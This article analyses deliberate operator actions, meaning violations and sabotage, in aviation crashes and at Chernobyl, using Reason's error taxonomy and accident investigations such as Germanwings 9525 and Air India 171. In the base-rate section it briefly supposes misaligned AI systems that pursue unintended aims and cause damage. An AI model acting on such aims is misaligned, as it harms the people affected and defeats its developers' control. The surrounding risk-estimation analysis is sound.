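# Deliberate Operator Actions in Aviation and Industrial Disasters

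## Errors, rule-breaking and intent to harm

In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 deliberately flew an airliner with 150 people aboard into a mountainside in the French Alps. In April 1986 the control-room crew of a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, departed from operating procedure to finish a test, and the reactor exploded. An operator is the person (or, more recently, the AI agent) with direct control of a hazardous system. In both cases an operator's deliberate action helped cause the disaster, but only the co-pilot intended that result.

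Since the 1980s, safety researchers have worked on how to distinguish errors, deliberate rule-breaking and intent to harm. Their main aim was to prevent accidents, since a remedy for forgetfulness does little to stop a crew from skipping a step on purpose. The same distinctions now matter to people who use the record of past disasters to get a starting figure for how likely an AI system is to cause one in pursuit of its own aims.

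### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Much of this work uses a classification by the psychologist James Reason. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008), a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, sorts errors by intention. If the person did not mean to act at all, the movement was involuntary and does not count as an error. If the person meant to act but the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. In a slip, attention fails and the person reaches for the wrong switch, for example. In a lapse, memory fails and the person omits a step. If the actions went as planned but missed their goal, the plan was wrong, and Reason calls the error a mistake.

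Slips and lapses happen mostly to people who are skilled at a task, because skill lets them act without paying much attention. Reason attributes about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips to strong habits that take over from the intended action. For example, a Welsh bus driver took a double-decker under a low bridge on a route he normally drove in a single-decker. Mistakes arise differently: a doctor may apply a sound rule to the wrong patient, or may face a new problem that no known rule covers and guess badly.

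Reason also warns against inferring a person's state of mind from the scale of the damage. The kind of absent-minded slip that makes someone switch on the wrong kitchen appliance can kill people if it happens in a control room, yet managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume that a fatal error must have been a huge one. Likewise, a terrible outcome is not evidence that anyone intended it.

### Violations

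In a violation, the operator knowingly breaks a rule without meaning to cause harm. Reason writes in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the next chapter of the same book, that Chernobyl first drew him to the subject. The crew's last acts before the explosions were deliberate and all aimed at completing the test, so he needed a category separate from error. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, also describes violations as intentional, usually well-meaning and rarely malicious.

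Four kinds of violation recur in the literature. Routine violations are shortcuts that have become habits. Reason compares them to the muddy tracks walkers leave across the grass of a city park when they ignore the architect's paths. They are common where an easier way exists and people are rarely punished for breaking the rule or rewarded for following it.

Workers commit situational violations when their workplace leaves them no way to do the job within the rules. British Rail's rule book prohibited shunters from standing between wagons while an engine pushed the wagons together, but some couplings were too short to fasten at any other time. Reason thinks such rules accumulate because rule-makers respond to each accident by prohibiting whatever preceded it. The range of permitted actions therefore shrinks, while the range of actions the job requires may stay the same.

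Optimising violations serve some purpose other than the task. A driver may speed for enjoyment, or a ship's officer may pass close to another vessel to relieve boredom and show off his skill. Exceptional violations occur in rare circumstances, often emergencies. For example, a worker trained to stay out of a gas-filled inspection pit may jump in after seeing a colleague collapse there.

*Bending The Rules* (Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, 2016), a paper on the oil and gas industry, adds the "unintentional violation", which someone commits without knowing or understanding the rule. The paper concedes that this stretches the word, since a violation strictly requires intent. Such cases belong with errors, though HSE notes that people often see mistakes caused by poor training as violations.

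These categories describe motives more than acts, which makes them hard for an outsider to apply. For *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, Jones, Phipps and Ashcroft (2018) interviewed 24 pharmacy staff about occasions when they had broken procedure. The three researchers classified the 31 violations separately, then agreed through discussion that 14 were routine, eight situational, five exceptional and four optimising. They classed supplying a controlled drug on a date other than the one on the prescription as optimising, and supplying one past its expiry date to a patient in urgent need of end-of-life care as exceptional. An inspector with only the dispensing log could hardly have told which violation was optimising and which was exceptional.

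The motives also differ in whose aims they serve. Reason links routine and optimising violations to the operator's personal goals of saving effort and seeking thrills, and situational violations to defects in the workplace. The shunter between the wagons shares his employer's aim, while the driver who speeds for pleasure also has an aim of his own, but neither intends to hurt anyone.

Very few unsafe acts end in damage or injury, as Reason observed in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), because a well-defended system fails only when several things go wrong together. Hudson and colleagues summarize this as a rough equation in which a violation plus an error makes a disaster. The violator removes one layer of protection, assuming that everyone else will do the right thing, and then somebody makes an error, such as dropping a hammer and causing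 a spark. They cite a survey of 1,656 drivers in which self-reported violations predicted involvement in accidents, after controlling for age, gender and amount of driving, while self-reported errors and lapses did not. An accident record that allows only one cause will therefore omit either the violation or the error.

### Two questions about intent

Most of this scheme can be reduced to two questions, whether the operator meant to depart from the rule or plan and whether the operator meant to cause harm (damage or death). The act was an error if the operator meant neither, a violation if the operator meant the departure but not the harm, and sabotage if the operator meant both. "Deliberate act" covers both violations and sabotage. The first question must be about the departure rather than the bodily action, because a person who makes a mistake intends every movement but fails to see that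 the plan is wrong.

| Type of act | Departure intended? | Harm intended? | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | No | No | Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster |
| Lapse | No | No | Coming home to find the letter you meant to post still on the hall table |
| Mistake | No | No | Taking a detour round a traffic jam and joining a longer queue |
| Routine violation | Yes | No | Cutting across the grass in a park that asks walkers to keep to the path |
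| Situational violation | Yes | No | Working alone in a pharmacy after hours, for want of staff, when procedure requires two people |
| Optimising violation | Yes | No | Driving above the speed limit for the fun of it |
| Exceptional violation | Yes | No | Driving through a red light to get an injured passenger to hospital |
| Sabotage | Yes | Yes | Smashing a railway signal |
| Malicious compliance | No | Yes, as disruption | Taking every rest break in the rule book so that the trains run late |

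Reason includes the last row because British train crews used to work to rule as a tactic in labour disputes. He considers this very different from sabotage, since the crews wanted disruption and endangered nobody. But it shows that an operator can set out to cause trouble without breaking any rules, and a search for rule-breaking would not find that operator.

The second question is harder, because an operator can foresee harm without wanting it. A US Coast Guard guide for marine investigators, which draws on Reason's work, uses the word sabotage only for acts with the explicit purpose of causing damage. Its example is a group of ship's engineers who built a pipe to discharge oily bilge water straight into the sea, because their pay depended on low maintenance costs. The example fits the definition badly, because the engineers wanted their bonuses and knowingly let others bear the harm from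 the oil. *Managing human reliability*, from Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum, has a better label for such conduct, the "reckless" violation, in which someone breaks rules despite known dangers to self and others. On the definitions above it remains a violation, since harm was not the aim, but it is far less innocent than taking the muddy track in the park.

Research on violations almost entirely excludes sabotage. Hudson and colleagues exclude wilful damage from their discussion. Reason also leaves it out of most of his book, though he adds that one cannot altogether discount malicious acts in hazardous work. Their findings on why operators break rules therefore concern people who meant no harm, and are weak evidence about people who did.

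### Base rates and what goes into them

A base rate is the number of recorded events divided by the exposure, which is the number of flights, hours or plant-years the records cover. A count means little without the exposure, so companies comparing their safety records divide injuries by the number of workers over a set period. The reference class is the set of past cases that supplies the base rate for a new case.

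Suppose fifty chemical plants each run for twenty years and have five major toxic releases between them (these figures are invented). The fifty plants are the reference class. The exposure is 50 × 20 = 1,000 plant-years, and the base rate is 5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.005 releases per plant-year, or one in every 200 plant-years. A company that plans to run a similar plant for thirty years should expect 30 × 0.005 = 0.15 releases, which gives about a 14 per cent chance of at least one.

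Now suppose that errors led to two of the five releases, violations led to another two, and an embittered worker caused the fifth on purpose. If the authority that keeps the figures refers the fifth case to the police and removes it from the accident table, the base rate drops to 0.004, although no plant has become safer. An analyst estimating the rate of sabotage alone has only one event, which at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is compatible with a true rate anywhere between roughly one in 40,000 plant-years and one in 180.

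The headings in accident tables can obscure whether an action was deliberate. Reason's 1990 paper reports an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, of 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984. The analysts found 387 root causes and classed 52 per cent of them as human performance problems. Of those, 16 per cent, or about 8 per cent of all root causes, came under "failure to follow procedures". That heading covers both an operator who forgot a step and one who skipped it to save time.

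### Why estimates of AI risk look to past disasters

AI agents have controlled hazardous systems for only a short time, so there is little operating history from which to estimate how often things go wrong. Aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry have decades of operating history and investigators' records of what went wrong. Someone estimating a rate for AI can use one of these industries as a reference class and adjust from there. This is a reasonable way to start, as long as the industry's figure covers the kind of event the estimator is worried about.

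For many estimators, that event involves misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Those aims might include damage, as the co-pilot's did, or the system might pursue some other goal at other people's expense and cause damage as a by-product, as the bilge-pipe engineers did. A well-aligned system can also cause an accident through something like a mistake.

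Estimators also need to consider propensity, which is how readily an operator or AI system tends to act in a given way when it can. This differs from a track record. Hudson and colleagues asked North Sea oil and gas workers whether they had recently broken rules and whether doing so troubled them. About 44 per cent said they had recently broken rules. Another 34 per cent had not, but the researchers judged from their answers that they would have no great difficulty doing so when the occasion came. A manager who looked only at the record would have grouped these workers with those who kept the rules and disliked breaking them, who made up less than a quarter of respondents. The figures are self-reported, and the researchers inferred future conduct from them. Still, a base rate drawn from past accidents has the same limitation as a track record, because it reflects how often operators had the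 occasion and how well the defences held, as well as what the operators were inclined to do.

Anyone who uses an accident base rate to estimate the risk from AI needs to know whether it already includes failures caused by an operator's own aims, and if so, which kinds. If it does, adding a separate allowance for misalignment may count the same failures twice, at least to the extent that human operators are a guide to AI systems. If the record-keepers excluded such failures, an estimate based on the rate alone omits them. The answer may also depend on the kind of failure. For example, accident tables may include a driver who speeds for pleasure, while a saboteur may appear in a police file instead.

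## Crash investigations where a pilot's intent was in question

A pilot who deliberately crashes an airliner commits sabotage, and if other people are aboard, the crash is a pilot murder-suicide. The pilot nearly always dies, so investigators cannot ask what he intended. They rely mainly on the flight data recorder, which stores the aircraft's movements and control settings, and the cockpit voice recorder, which stores speech and other sounds on the flight deck. In a few crashes, investigators have officially found from this evidence that a pilot acted deliberately. In others, national agencies have disagreed about the evidence, or the responsible agency has published no conclusion.

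### Germanwings flight 9525

The Germanwings crash left unusually complete evidence. Both recorders survived, and they also held data from the crew's previous flight. Most of what follows comes from the *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigation agency.

On the morning of 24 March 2015, the crew flew an Airbus A320 from Düsseldorf to Barcelona, and the captain left the cockpit for four and a half minutes. Air traffic control told the co-pilot to descend to 35,000 feet. He did, but he also set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, the lowest value an A320 accepts, for three seconds, then to the maximum of 49,000 feet, and then back to 35,000. After controllers cleared him to descend to 21,000 feet, he set the target to 100 feet again and kept it there for most of the next hundred seconds. He settled on 25,000 feet two seconds before the buzzer sounded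 for the captain's return. Because of the autopilot modes in use, none of these changes altered the aircraft's path. Controllers' screens in France did not then display the altitude a pilot had selected, so nobody on the ground could have noticed.

These settings are the best recorded evidence of planning. Without them, the descent on the return flight might have been an impulse.

The return flight left Barcelona at 9:00 UTC and levelled off at 38,000 feet. At 9:30 the captain said he was leaving the cockpit and asked the co-pilot to take over the radio. Twenty-six seconds after the door closed, the target altitude changed from 38,000 feet to 100 feet within one second, and the aircraft began to descend with its engines at idle. A pilot must select a lower altitude and then pull the knob to start this kind of descent. Over the next four minutes the co-pilot changed the target speed several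 times, ending at 350 knots, the fastest setting available.

The co-pilot answered none of the calls from civil and military controllers. About four minutes after the captain left, someone used the buzzer to request access to the cockpit. The voice recording then contains four calls from the cabin interphone, repeated knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened and, in the last minute and a half, what sound like violent blows against the door. The aircraft hit the mountainside just over ten minutes after the descent began, killing everyone aboard.

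The recorder picked up one person's breathing until seven seconds before impact. BEA attributed it to the co-pilot because it continued at times when the captain was talking and stopped when the co-pilot was eating. The co-pilot could not have kept adjusting the speed if he had fainted, though the breathing alone would not have ruled that out. The flight data also showed no technical fault that could have contributed to the crash.

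The evidence about the door is less direct. In May 2015, BEA flew a similar A320 near Hamburg and recorded the sounds of its switches, seats and doors to compare with the accident recording. The comparison identified seat movements but not the switch that locks the cockpit door, because its sound is faint and inconsistent. BEA still concluded that the co-pilot kept the door locked, since he did not respond to any request for access.

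He had also hidden an illness from his employer. Severe depression had interrupted his training in 2008, and his medical certificate later carried a condition that it would become invalid if the depression returned. From December 2014 he consulted several doctors. On 10 March 2015 one of them suspected psychosis and referred him for psychiatric hospital treatment. Two days later the same doctor signed him off work for 19 days, including the day of the crash, but nobody sent the sick note to Germanwings. The BEA thought he probably feared losing his right to fly. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training, and he wrote in a December 2014 email that the condition on his medical certificate made it harder to insure against loss of income.

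The BEA attributed the collision to the co-pilot's "deliberate and planned action". It also found that the medical certification process, which relied on pilots to report any decline in their health between examinations, had failed to keep him from flying. In 2017, the co-pilot's father publicly rejected the finding that his son acted deliberately.

### LAM Mozambique flight 470

Sixteen months before the Germanwings crash, an Embraer 190 of LAM, Mozambique's national airline, crashed in a Namibian national park on its way from Maputo to Luanda, killing all 33 people aboard. The BEA's summary of the case closely resembles its account of the Germanwings crash. The co-pilot went to the toilet, leaving the captain alone in the cockpit. Three altitude selections then commanded a descent to the ground, while the voice recorder picked up knocking and calls from people trying to get into the cockpit.

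Namibia's Directorate of Aircraft Accident Investigations (2016) led the inquiry into the crash of C9-EMC, an Embraer 190. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, an online collection, the directorate's final report attributed the crash to inputs to the automatic flight systems by "the person believed to be the Captain", who was alone on the flight deck. That wording gives no reason for the inputs. The Namibian's *Mozambique plane crash was intentional report*, however, stated that the directorate's report confirmed an intentional crash. Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Embraer ERJ 190-100 IGW (ERJ-190AR) C9-EMC* files the crash under unlawful interference, the legal term for acts such as hijacking and sabotage, although its narrative calls an intentional act only "likely".

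The inference is still strong. A pilot might select one wrong altitude by mistake, but three selections that led to the ground, with colleagues knocking at the door, are hard to explain that way. The investigators also learned that in the year before the crash the captain had gone through a divorce, his son had died in a car crash and one of his daughters had undergone heart surgery. These events suggest a possible motive but are much weaker evidence of intent than the altitude selections.

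### How investigators infer intent

In both cases, investigators establish which commands the aircraft received and who could have given them. They then ask whether a fault could have produced the same result, and whether the pilot behaved like someone trying to save the aircraft. Agencies have disagreed when part of this evidence was missing or ambiguous.

In December 1997, SilkAir flight 185, a Boeing 737, was cruising at 35,000 feet over Indonesia when, according to BEA's summary, its flight recorders stopped one after the other. They therefore captured none of the sudden descent that followed. The aircraft crashed into a river without a distress call, killing 104 people. Indonesia's transport safety committee led the investigation and could not determine the cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part because Boeing is American, thought intentional action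 by a pilot could explain the crash. It argued that the flight path fitted sustained nose-down commands, that someone had probably disconnected the voice recorder, and that the crew could have recovered from the dive but did not try.

Neither agency had found a mechanical cause, so they disagreed largely about what that absence proved. When investigators have good data and most of the wreckage, not finding a fault is decent evidence that there was none. Here the aircraft was shattered and the dive was not recorded, so investigators could more easily have missed a fault. The NTSB's case therefore depended on several pieces of circumstantial evidence that supported the same conclusion.

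Investigators had recordings of EgyptAir flight 990's descent. The Boeing 767 was cruising over the Atlantic in October 1999 when the captain left a relief co-pilot alone in the cockpit. According to BEA's summary, the autopilot then disengaged and the data showed nose-down inputs. The captain returned and asked the co-pilot several times to help him raise the nose ("pull with me"), but the co-pilot continued to command nose down. The aircraft climbed again for a time, then descended into the sea. All 217 people aboard died.

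The NTSB led the investigation of EgyptAir Flight 990 and concluded in 2002 that the relief co-pilot's control inputs had caused the crash, but it could not determine his reasons. Egypt's civil aviation authority disagreed and argued for a mechanical failure of the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. In ground and simulator tests, the NTSB had found that the elevator failures it examined did not match the recorded flight and that a crew could have recovered from them. Such tests can provide strong evidence against a specific theory, but they cannot rule out failures that nobody has thought to simulate, so critics can always propose another.

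The cockpit voice recording also left the relief co-pilot's intent unclear. He repeated an Arabic phrase that the NTSB translated as "I rely on God". Some listeners took it for a farewell, while Egyptian officials called it an everyday expression. A religious man might well say it before killing himself or in an emergency he had not caused.

Malaysia Airlines flight 370, a Boeing 777 with 239 people aboard, disappeared in March 2014. It had turned away from its route to Beijing and, according to later analysis of satellite signals, flown on for hours. Malaysia's investigators reported in 2018 that someone had probably made the turn by hand. Without the recorders or the main wreckage, they could not determine the cause or rule out interference by a third party. A turn made by hand is good evidence that somebody chose to leave the route, but it reveals little about why, since a pilot may also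 turn back because of smoke or a technical problem.

### China Eastern flight 5735

On 21 March 2022, a China Eastern Boeing 737-800 flying from Kunming to Guangzhou dived into a forested hillside, killing all 132 people aboard. Chinese authorities lead the investigation, but the NTSB's laboratory in Washington analysed the flight data recorder. According to The Straits Times' *Probe into fatal China Eastern plane crash*, the NTSB released its 2022 report on the data on 1 May 2026 in response to a freedom of information request.

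The data show that both engines' fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff" while the aircraft was cruising at 29,000 feet, and that the engines then slowed. *US report China Eastern jet fuel supply was off*, a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, adds that the switches moved simultaneously. A pilot has to pull each switch up before moving it, so a sleeve or an elbow is unlikely to have moved them.

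This guard does less to rule out a slip caused by habit. Neil Campbell, a former Australian air safety investigator, told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that crews routinely turn the switches off after landing but almost never in flight. A tired pilot could in principle carry out the after-landing routine at the wrong moment, but cruising at 29,000 feet has little in common with arriving at the gate. Campbell thought the movement looked like a "deliberate event".

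The flight data give no indication that anyone returned the fuel switches to "run". David Soucie, a safety analyst quoted by Regan (2026) in *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022*, also reasoned that pilots who had cut the fuel by mistake would have tried to restore it. This inference is sensible, but only for the period the data cover. Hindustan Times' *China's 2022 plane crash detail brings lens back on fuel switch* explains that the data recorder had no battery and lost power at about 26,000 feet, once the engines no longer drove the generators, so it would not have recorded an attempt to restart the engines lower down.

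The cockpit voice recorder has a battery that can run it for at least ten minutes without the generators, so it probably holds much of what the crew said during the dive. The Chinese authorities have not released its contents. They have reportedly cited national security as a reason for not publishing a final report, and in March 2026 China's aviation regulator issued no update on the crash's anniversary for the second year in a row. Reuters reported in 2022 that investigators were focusing on the crew's actions and had found no evidence of a technical malfunction. None of this is an official finding that someone aboard crashed the aircraft on purpose, and the published data do not show who moved the switches.

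### Air India flight 171

Fuel switches are also central to the Air India investigation, but unlike in the Chinese one, the investigating agency has published a preliminary report. On 12 June 2025 a Boeing 787 bound for London Gatwick crashed into a medical college hostel about half a minute after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 on the ground.

India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) issued its preliminary report a month later. According to the Hindustan Times, the AAIB found that both fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart, three seconds after the aircraft left the ground. Financial Express' *AI 171 crash anniversary* (2026) reports that one pilot then asked why the fuel had been cut off and the other denied touching the switches. The switches then went back to "run" and both engines began to relight, but the aircraft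 was too low to recover. The AAIB did not establish why the switches had moved, and cautioned that it was "too early to reach any definite conclusions".

Soucie's test is of little help here. The fuel supply was restored, as one would expect after a mistake, but there were two pilots, and the one who restored it may not have been the one who cut it off. The denial is also ambiguous, since it could have come from a pilot who had not touched the switches, had moved them without noticing, or was lying.

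It is also possible that nobody moved the fuel switches. A flight data recorder registers an electrical signal that corresponds to a switch's position, and the Federation of Indian Pilots argues that an electrical defect could have cut the fuel automatically. The Indian Express' *Air India crash probe still on* (2026) reports that some safety experts and a few Boeing whistleblowers also favour an electrical or systems failure. Investigators can partly test this because the engines' control computers have their own memory, which, according to Financial Express, may show where the cutoff command came from and whether the signal is consistent with someone moving the switches by hand. Investigators travelled to France to examine such data and sent the engines to specialised facilities in the United States.

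Much of what the public has heard goes beyond the preliminary report. Reuters cited an unnamed source, briefed on American officials' early assessment, who claimed that the cockpit recording supported the view that the captain had cut off the fuel. In 2026 the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, citing sources in Western aviation agencies, reported that India's final report would describe an "almost certainly" intentional act by one of the pilots. The next day, Hindustan Times' *‘No final conclusions in AI 171 crash probe’* carried the AAIB's reply that reports of a finished investigation were "incorrect and speculative" and that it had reached no final conclusions. Some press accounts err in the pilots' favour. ABC Color's *La India prevé concluir en un mes la investigación del accidente* (2026) stated that the recording proved neither pilot had touched the switches, although the other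 accounts describe only a denial by one pilot.

The captain's 91-year-old father has asked India's Supreme Court for an independent judicial inquiry and says that people are deliberately trying to blame his son. The court has observed that the preliminary report implies nothing against the captain. Jain (2026), in *Air India Crash*, reported from a July hearing that the court had called on the government to let the pilots' federation submit relevant material to AAIB investigators. On 30 November 2026 the federation wrote to the AAIB about an electrical failure and fire on the same aircraft in January 2022. According to Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash*, the federation does not claim in the letter that the incident "necessarily caused or contributed to" the crash, but asks whether anyone conclusively identified and fixed the underlying defect before the aircraft returned to service.

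The final report has missed several deadlines. In February 2026 the Supreme Court gave the AAIB three weeks to submit it. In May the aviation minister expected the investigation to take about another month. IANS's *AI-171 probe in final stage, report being finalised under international rules* (2026) reported in September that the government had promised to give the court a final draft in a sealed cover in the first week of October. According to Mehta's *Air India AI 171 Crash*, the government asked on 18 November for another two to three weeks. Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026), which covered the federation's letter, described the report as still awaited, with no date set.

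| Flight and deaths | Lead agency | Finding | Main evidence | Dissent or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germanwings 9525 (2015), 150 | BEA, France | Deliberate and planned act by the co-pilot | Altitude settings on two flights, speed changes, locked door, hidden illness | Co-pilot's father rejects the finding |
| LAM 470 (2013), 33 | Directorate of Aircraft Accident Investigations, Namibia | Inputs by the person believed to be the captain | Three altitude selections, knocking at the door | Cause statement gives no motive |
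| SilkAir 185 (1997), 104 | National Transportation Safety Committee, Indonesia | Cause undetermined | Recorders stopped before the dive; no technical explanation found | NTSB: intentional pilot action could explain the crash |
| EgyptAir 990 (1999), 217 | NTSB, United States | Relief co-pilot's control inputs; reason undetermined | Recorded inputs, voices, simulator tests | Egypt: mechanical failure of the elevators |
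| Malaysia Airlines 370 (2014), 239 | Malaysian investigation team | Cause undetermined | Radar, satellite signals, some debris | No recorders; third-party interference not excluded |
| China Eastern 5735 (2022), 132 | Civil Aviation Administration of China | No final report | Both fuel switches moved to cutoff in cruise | Outside experts infer intent; voice recording unreleased |
| Air India 171 (2025), 260 | AAIB, India | Preliminary report only; no cause given | Fuel switches moved to cutoff, then back; one pilot's denial | Captain's father and pilots' federation object to blaming the crew |

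### The cockpit door and the two-person rule

The cockpit door that kept the Germanwings captain out was a response to the hijackings of 11 September 2001. International standards began to require large passenger aircraft to have a cockpit door that resists gunfire, grenade fragments and forced entry, and that either pilot can lock from the inside. An American team that recommended stronger doors judged the safety risks they might create to be small compared with the threat of intruders.

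On the Germanwings A320, a crew member who wanted to enter the cockpit typed a code on a keypad, which sounded a buzzer inside for one second. A pilot could then unlock the door with a switch. If nobody responded, perhaps because the pilots had lost consciousness, the person outside could type an emergency code. The buzzer would sound for 15 seconds, and then the door would unlock for five seconds. But a pilot could also move the switch to "lock", which overrode the emergency code and disabled the keypad for five minutes. The pilot could select "lock" again before the five minutes ran out.

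The door's designers had provided for a pilot who was unable to answer, but they also allowed a conscious pilot to refuse entry. They had little choice if the door was to stop a hijacker who had forced the code out of a flight attendant. After the captain left, the voice recorder picked up a single one-second buzz, which BEA took for a routine request. No 15-second buzz followed, so the co-pilot may have disabled the keypad, although BEA could not hear the switch on the recording.

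A locked cockpit door can also protect passengers from a pilot who is outside it. In 2012 a JetBlue captain became incoherent on a flight from New York to Las Vegas and left the cockpit. The first officer had an off-duty captain take the empty seat. When the disturbed captain ran back and tried to enter his door code, the first officer called on passengers to restrain him, then diverted the flight and landed safely.

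Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines reassess the risk of a pilot leaving the cockpit, and either keep at least two authorised people there at all times or take equivalent precautions. In practice, a flight attendant stays in the cockpit while a pilot is out. The attendant's job is to help open and close the door, so this arrangement assumes that the attendant could at least let the absent pilot back in.

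One drawback of the rule was that it gave more people access to the flight deck. A task force led by EASA considered this in 2015 and noted that many airlines outside Europe had long used the procedure without reported problems. It recommended keeping the rule and evaluating its benefits after a year. A German task force also concluded that the rule increased safety, but the pilots' and flight attendants' unions suggested abolishing it. In 2016 EASA let airlines decide based on their own risk assessments, and in 2017 the Lufthansa Group, Germanwings' parent, and other German airlines dropped the rule.

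EASA could not have learned much from a one-year evaluation about the rule's main benefit, preventing deliberate crashes, because they are so rare that a year without one was likely with or without the rule. The individual cases are more informative, although they support different conclusions.

LAM already had a two-person cockpit policy in 2013. African Aerospace reports that investigators praised the airline for procedures well above the international minimum. But the voice recorder captured no conversation after the co-pilot left, which suggests that nobody took his place. The investigators listed this breach of the policy as a contributing factor. If they were right, the crew removed a barrier to sabotage by not following the policy. It is unknown whether the breach was part of the captain's plan, a routine violation or a simple lapse.

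In other cases a second person was present but could not prevent the crash. BEA's list includes a 1994 Royal Air Maroc flight whose captain, by its account, deliberately flew the aircraft into the ground while the co-pilot tried to counter him. In 1982, a Japan Airlines flight crashed short of the runway in Tokyo after the captain pushed the control column forward with both hands and the co-pilot could not pull it back. On EgyptAir 990, the captain returned to the cockpit but could not prevent the crash. If trained pilots at the controls could not stop a colleague, a flight attendant on a spare seat probably could not either. The two-person cockpit rule may do more to deter a pilot who plans to act when alone, as the Germanwings co-pilot did, and to get the door open early.

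One airline had fitted a partition that closes off the toilet and galley from the passengers, so that the cockpit door can stay unlocked while a pilot is out. BEA concluded that this design would not have prevented the Germanwings crash either, because the remaining pilot could still lock the door.

### What an accident report can establish

Accident agencies investigate to prevent further accidents. The BEA states at the front of its report that it does not aim to assign blame or liability. The AAIB made the same point in an interim statement on the first anniversary of the Air India crash, according to NDTV Profit's *AI171 Final Crash Report To Be Out Soon, Says AAIB*. A finding that a pilot acted deliberately therefore helps explain the crash but is not a verdict, and nobody has tested it against a defence as a criminal court would.

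A suspected crime can also change who investigates a crash. After hearing the Germanwings voice recording, BEA suspected unlawful interference, and European rules required it to pass its evidence to the judicial authorities immediately. The same rules let BEA decide whether to continue its own safety investigation. It chose to continue, which is why there is a BEA final report on the co-pilot's altitude settings, his illness and the cockpit door.

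Investigators can establish physical actions, such as a knob turned at a particular second, more reliably than a pilot's state of mind. The Germanwings co-pilot's relatives and private doctors exercised their right to refuse interviews, and the BEA could not reach an unambiguous diagnosis. Most of the experts it consulted thought the records were consistent with a psychotic depressive episode, but they could not rule out other mental illnesses.

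A pilot's intent may remain unclear even after a diagnosis. The Japanese commission that investigated the 1982 crash attributed the actions of the captain, who had schizophrenia, to a mental problem. He plainly meant to push the control column, but a delusion can change what a person believes an action will do. The push alone therefore does not establish that he wanted to kill his passengers, 24 of whom died. The two questions that separate errors, violations and sabotage can be answered only if an observer can identify the person's aims, which psychosis can make difficult.

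These uncertainties make the cases hard to count. BEA searched its own database and that of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations' aviation agency, and listed twelve events since 1980. The list includes crashes that BEA describes as deliberate, crashes in which it could not rule out intent, and flights on which a crew member's mental disturbance affected safety, including one on which a flight attendant had an acute anxiety attack and nobody died. Counting all twelve as attempted murder-suicides would therefore badly overstate the number. A count limited to cases with a settled official finding would omit SilkAir 185 and, as long as China publishes no report, China Eastern 5735.

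Case reports are also a poor guide to which pilots will crash a plane deliberately. Colleagues who flew with the Germanwings co-pilot in his last months reported no concerns about his behaviour to investigators, and his examiners rated his flying above standard. Many pilots go through losses like the LAM captain's divorce and bereavement and continue to fly safely. Accident investigations do not examine those pilots, so their reports cannot show whether such losses raise the risk, or by how much.

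## Chernobyl and other industrial accidents blamed on deliberate acts

Investigators disagreed about whether the crew at Chernobyl had knowingly broken rules and how far this had contributed to the explosion, but they never suspected the crew of wanting to destroy the reactor. In 1986, an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accepted a Soviet account that mostly blamed the operators. In 1992, the group withdrew several of the charges and gave more weight to the reactor's design.

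### A test of safety equipment

A nuclear reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, and the cooling pumps need electricity. If Unit 4 at Chernobyl lost outside power, diesel generators would take over, but they needed time to start. Engineers hoped to fill the gap with the turbine, which keeps spinning for a while after its steam is cut off. The IAEA's advisers, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), described the test in their *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. The engineers wanted to show that a new voltage regulator could get enough power from the slowing turbine to run an emergency cooling pump for 40 to 50 seconds. Previous tests had failed because the voltage dropped too soon.

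The crew planned to run the test on 25 April 1986, just before a routine maintenance shutdown. They would reduce the reactor's heat output from 3,200 megawatts (MW) to between 700 and 1,000, then cut off steam to the turbine. By early afternoon they had reached half power, but the grid dispatcher still needed the electricity and made them wait about nine hours. At 00:28 on 26 April, after the night shift had taken over, the output fell unexpectedly to about 30 MW. The crew raised it to 200 MW and decided to run the test at that level.

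At 01:23:04 the operators shut off steam to the turbine. Thirty-six seconds later, one of them pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sends the control rods into the core. The power surged, and explosions destroyed the reactor within seconds. INSAG-1 reports that 31 plant staff and emergency workers died.

### Why pressing the shutdown button was dangerous

In a reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. Control rods slow this chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. Engineers call the reaction's tendency to grow or shrink "reactivity".

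Water carried heat out of the core of Unit 4, a Soviet RBMK reactor, and also absorbed some neutrons. Graphite blocks kept the chain reaction going whether or not water was present. When water boiled into steam, less of it was left to absorb neutrons, so the power tended to rise, which produced more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, where "voids" are the steam bubbles. The danger was greatest at low power, where a small rise in output produced a large increase in the volume of steam.

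The operating reactivity margin is the absorbing capacity the control rods still have inside the core, expressed as a number of whole rods. After operators reduce a reactor's power, xenon builds up in the fuel and absorbs neutrons. The operators compensate by pulling rods out, which lowers the margin. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, explained that a low margin made the void coefficient more strongly positive. It also left most of the rods at the top of the core, where they could do little to stop a power surge. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

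The rods also had a defect. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod, and when the rod was fully out, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite in the lower core. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the rod at first added reactivity at the bottom of the core. With nearly all the rods withdrawn, an emergency shutdown could therefore begin with a surge in power.

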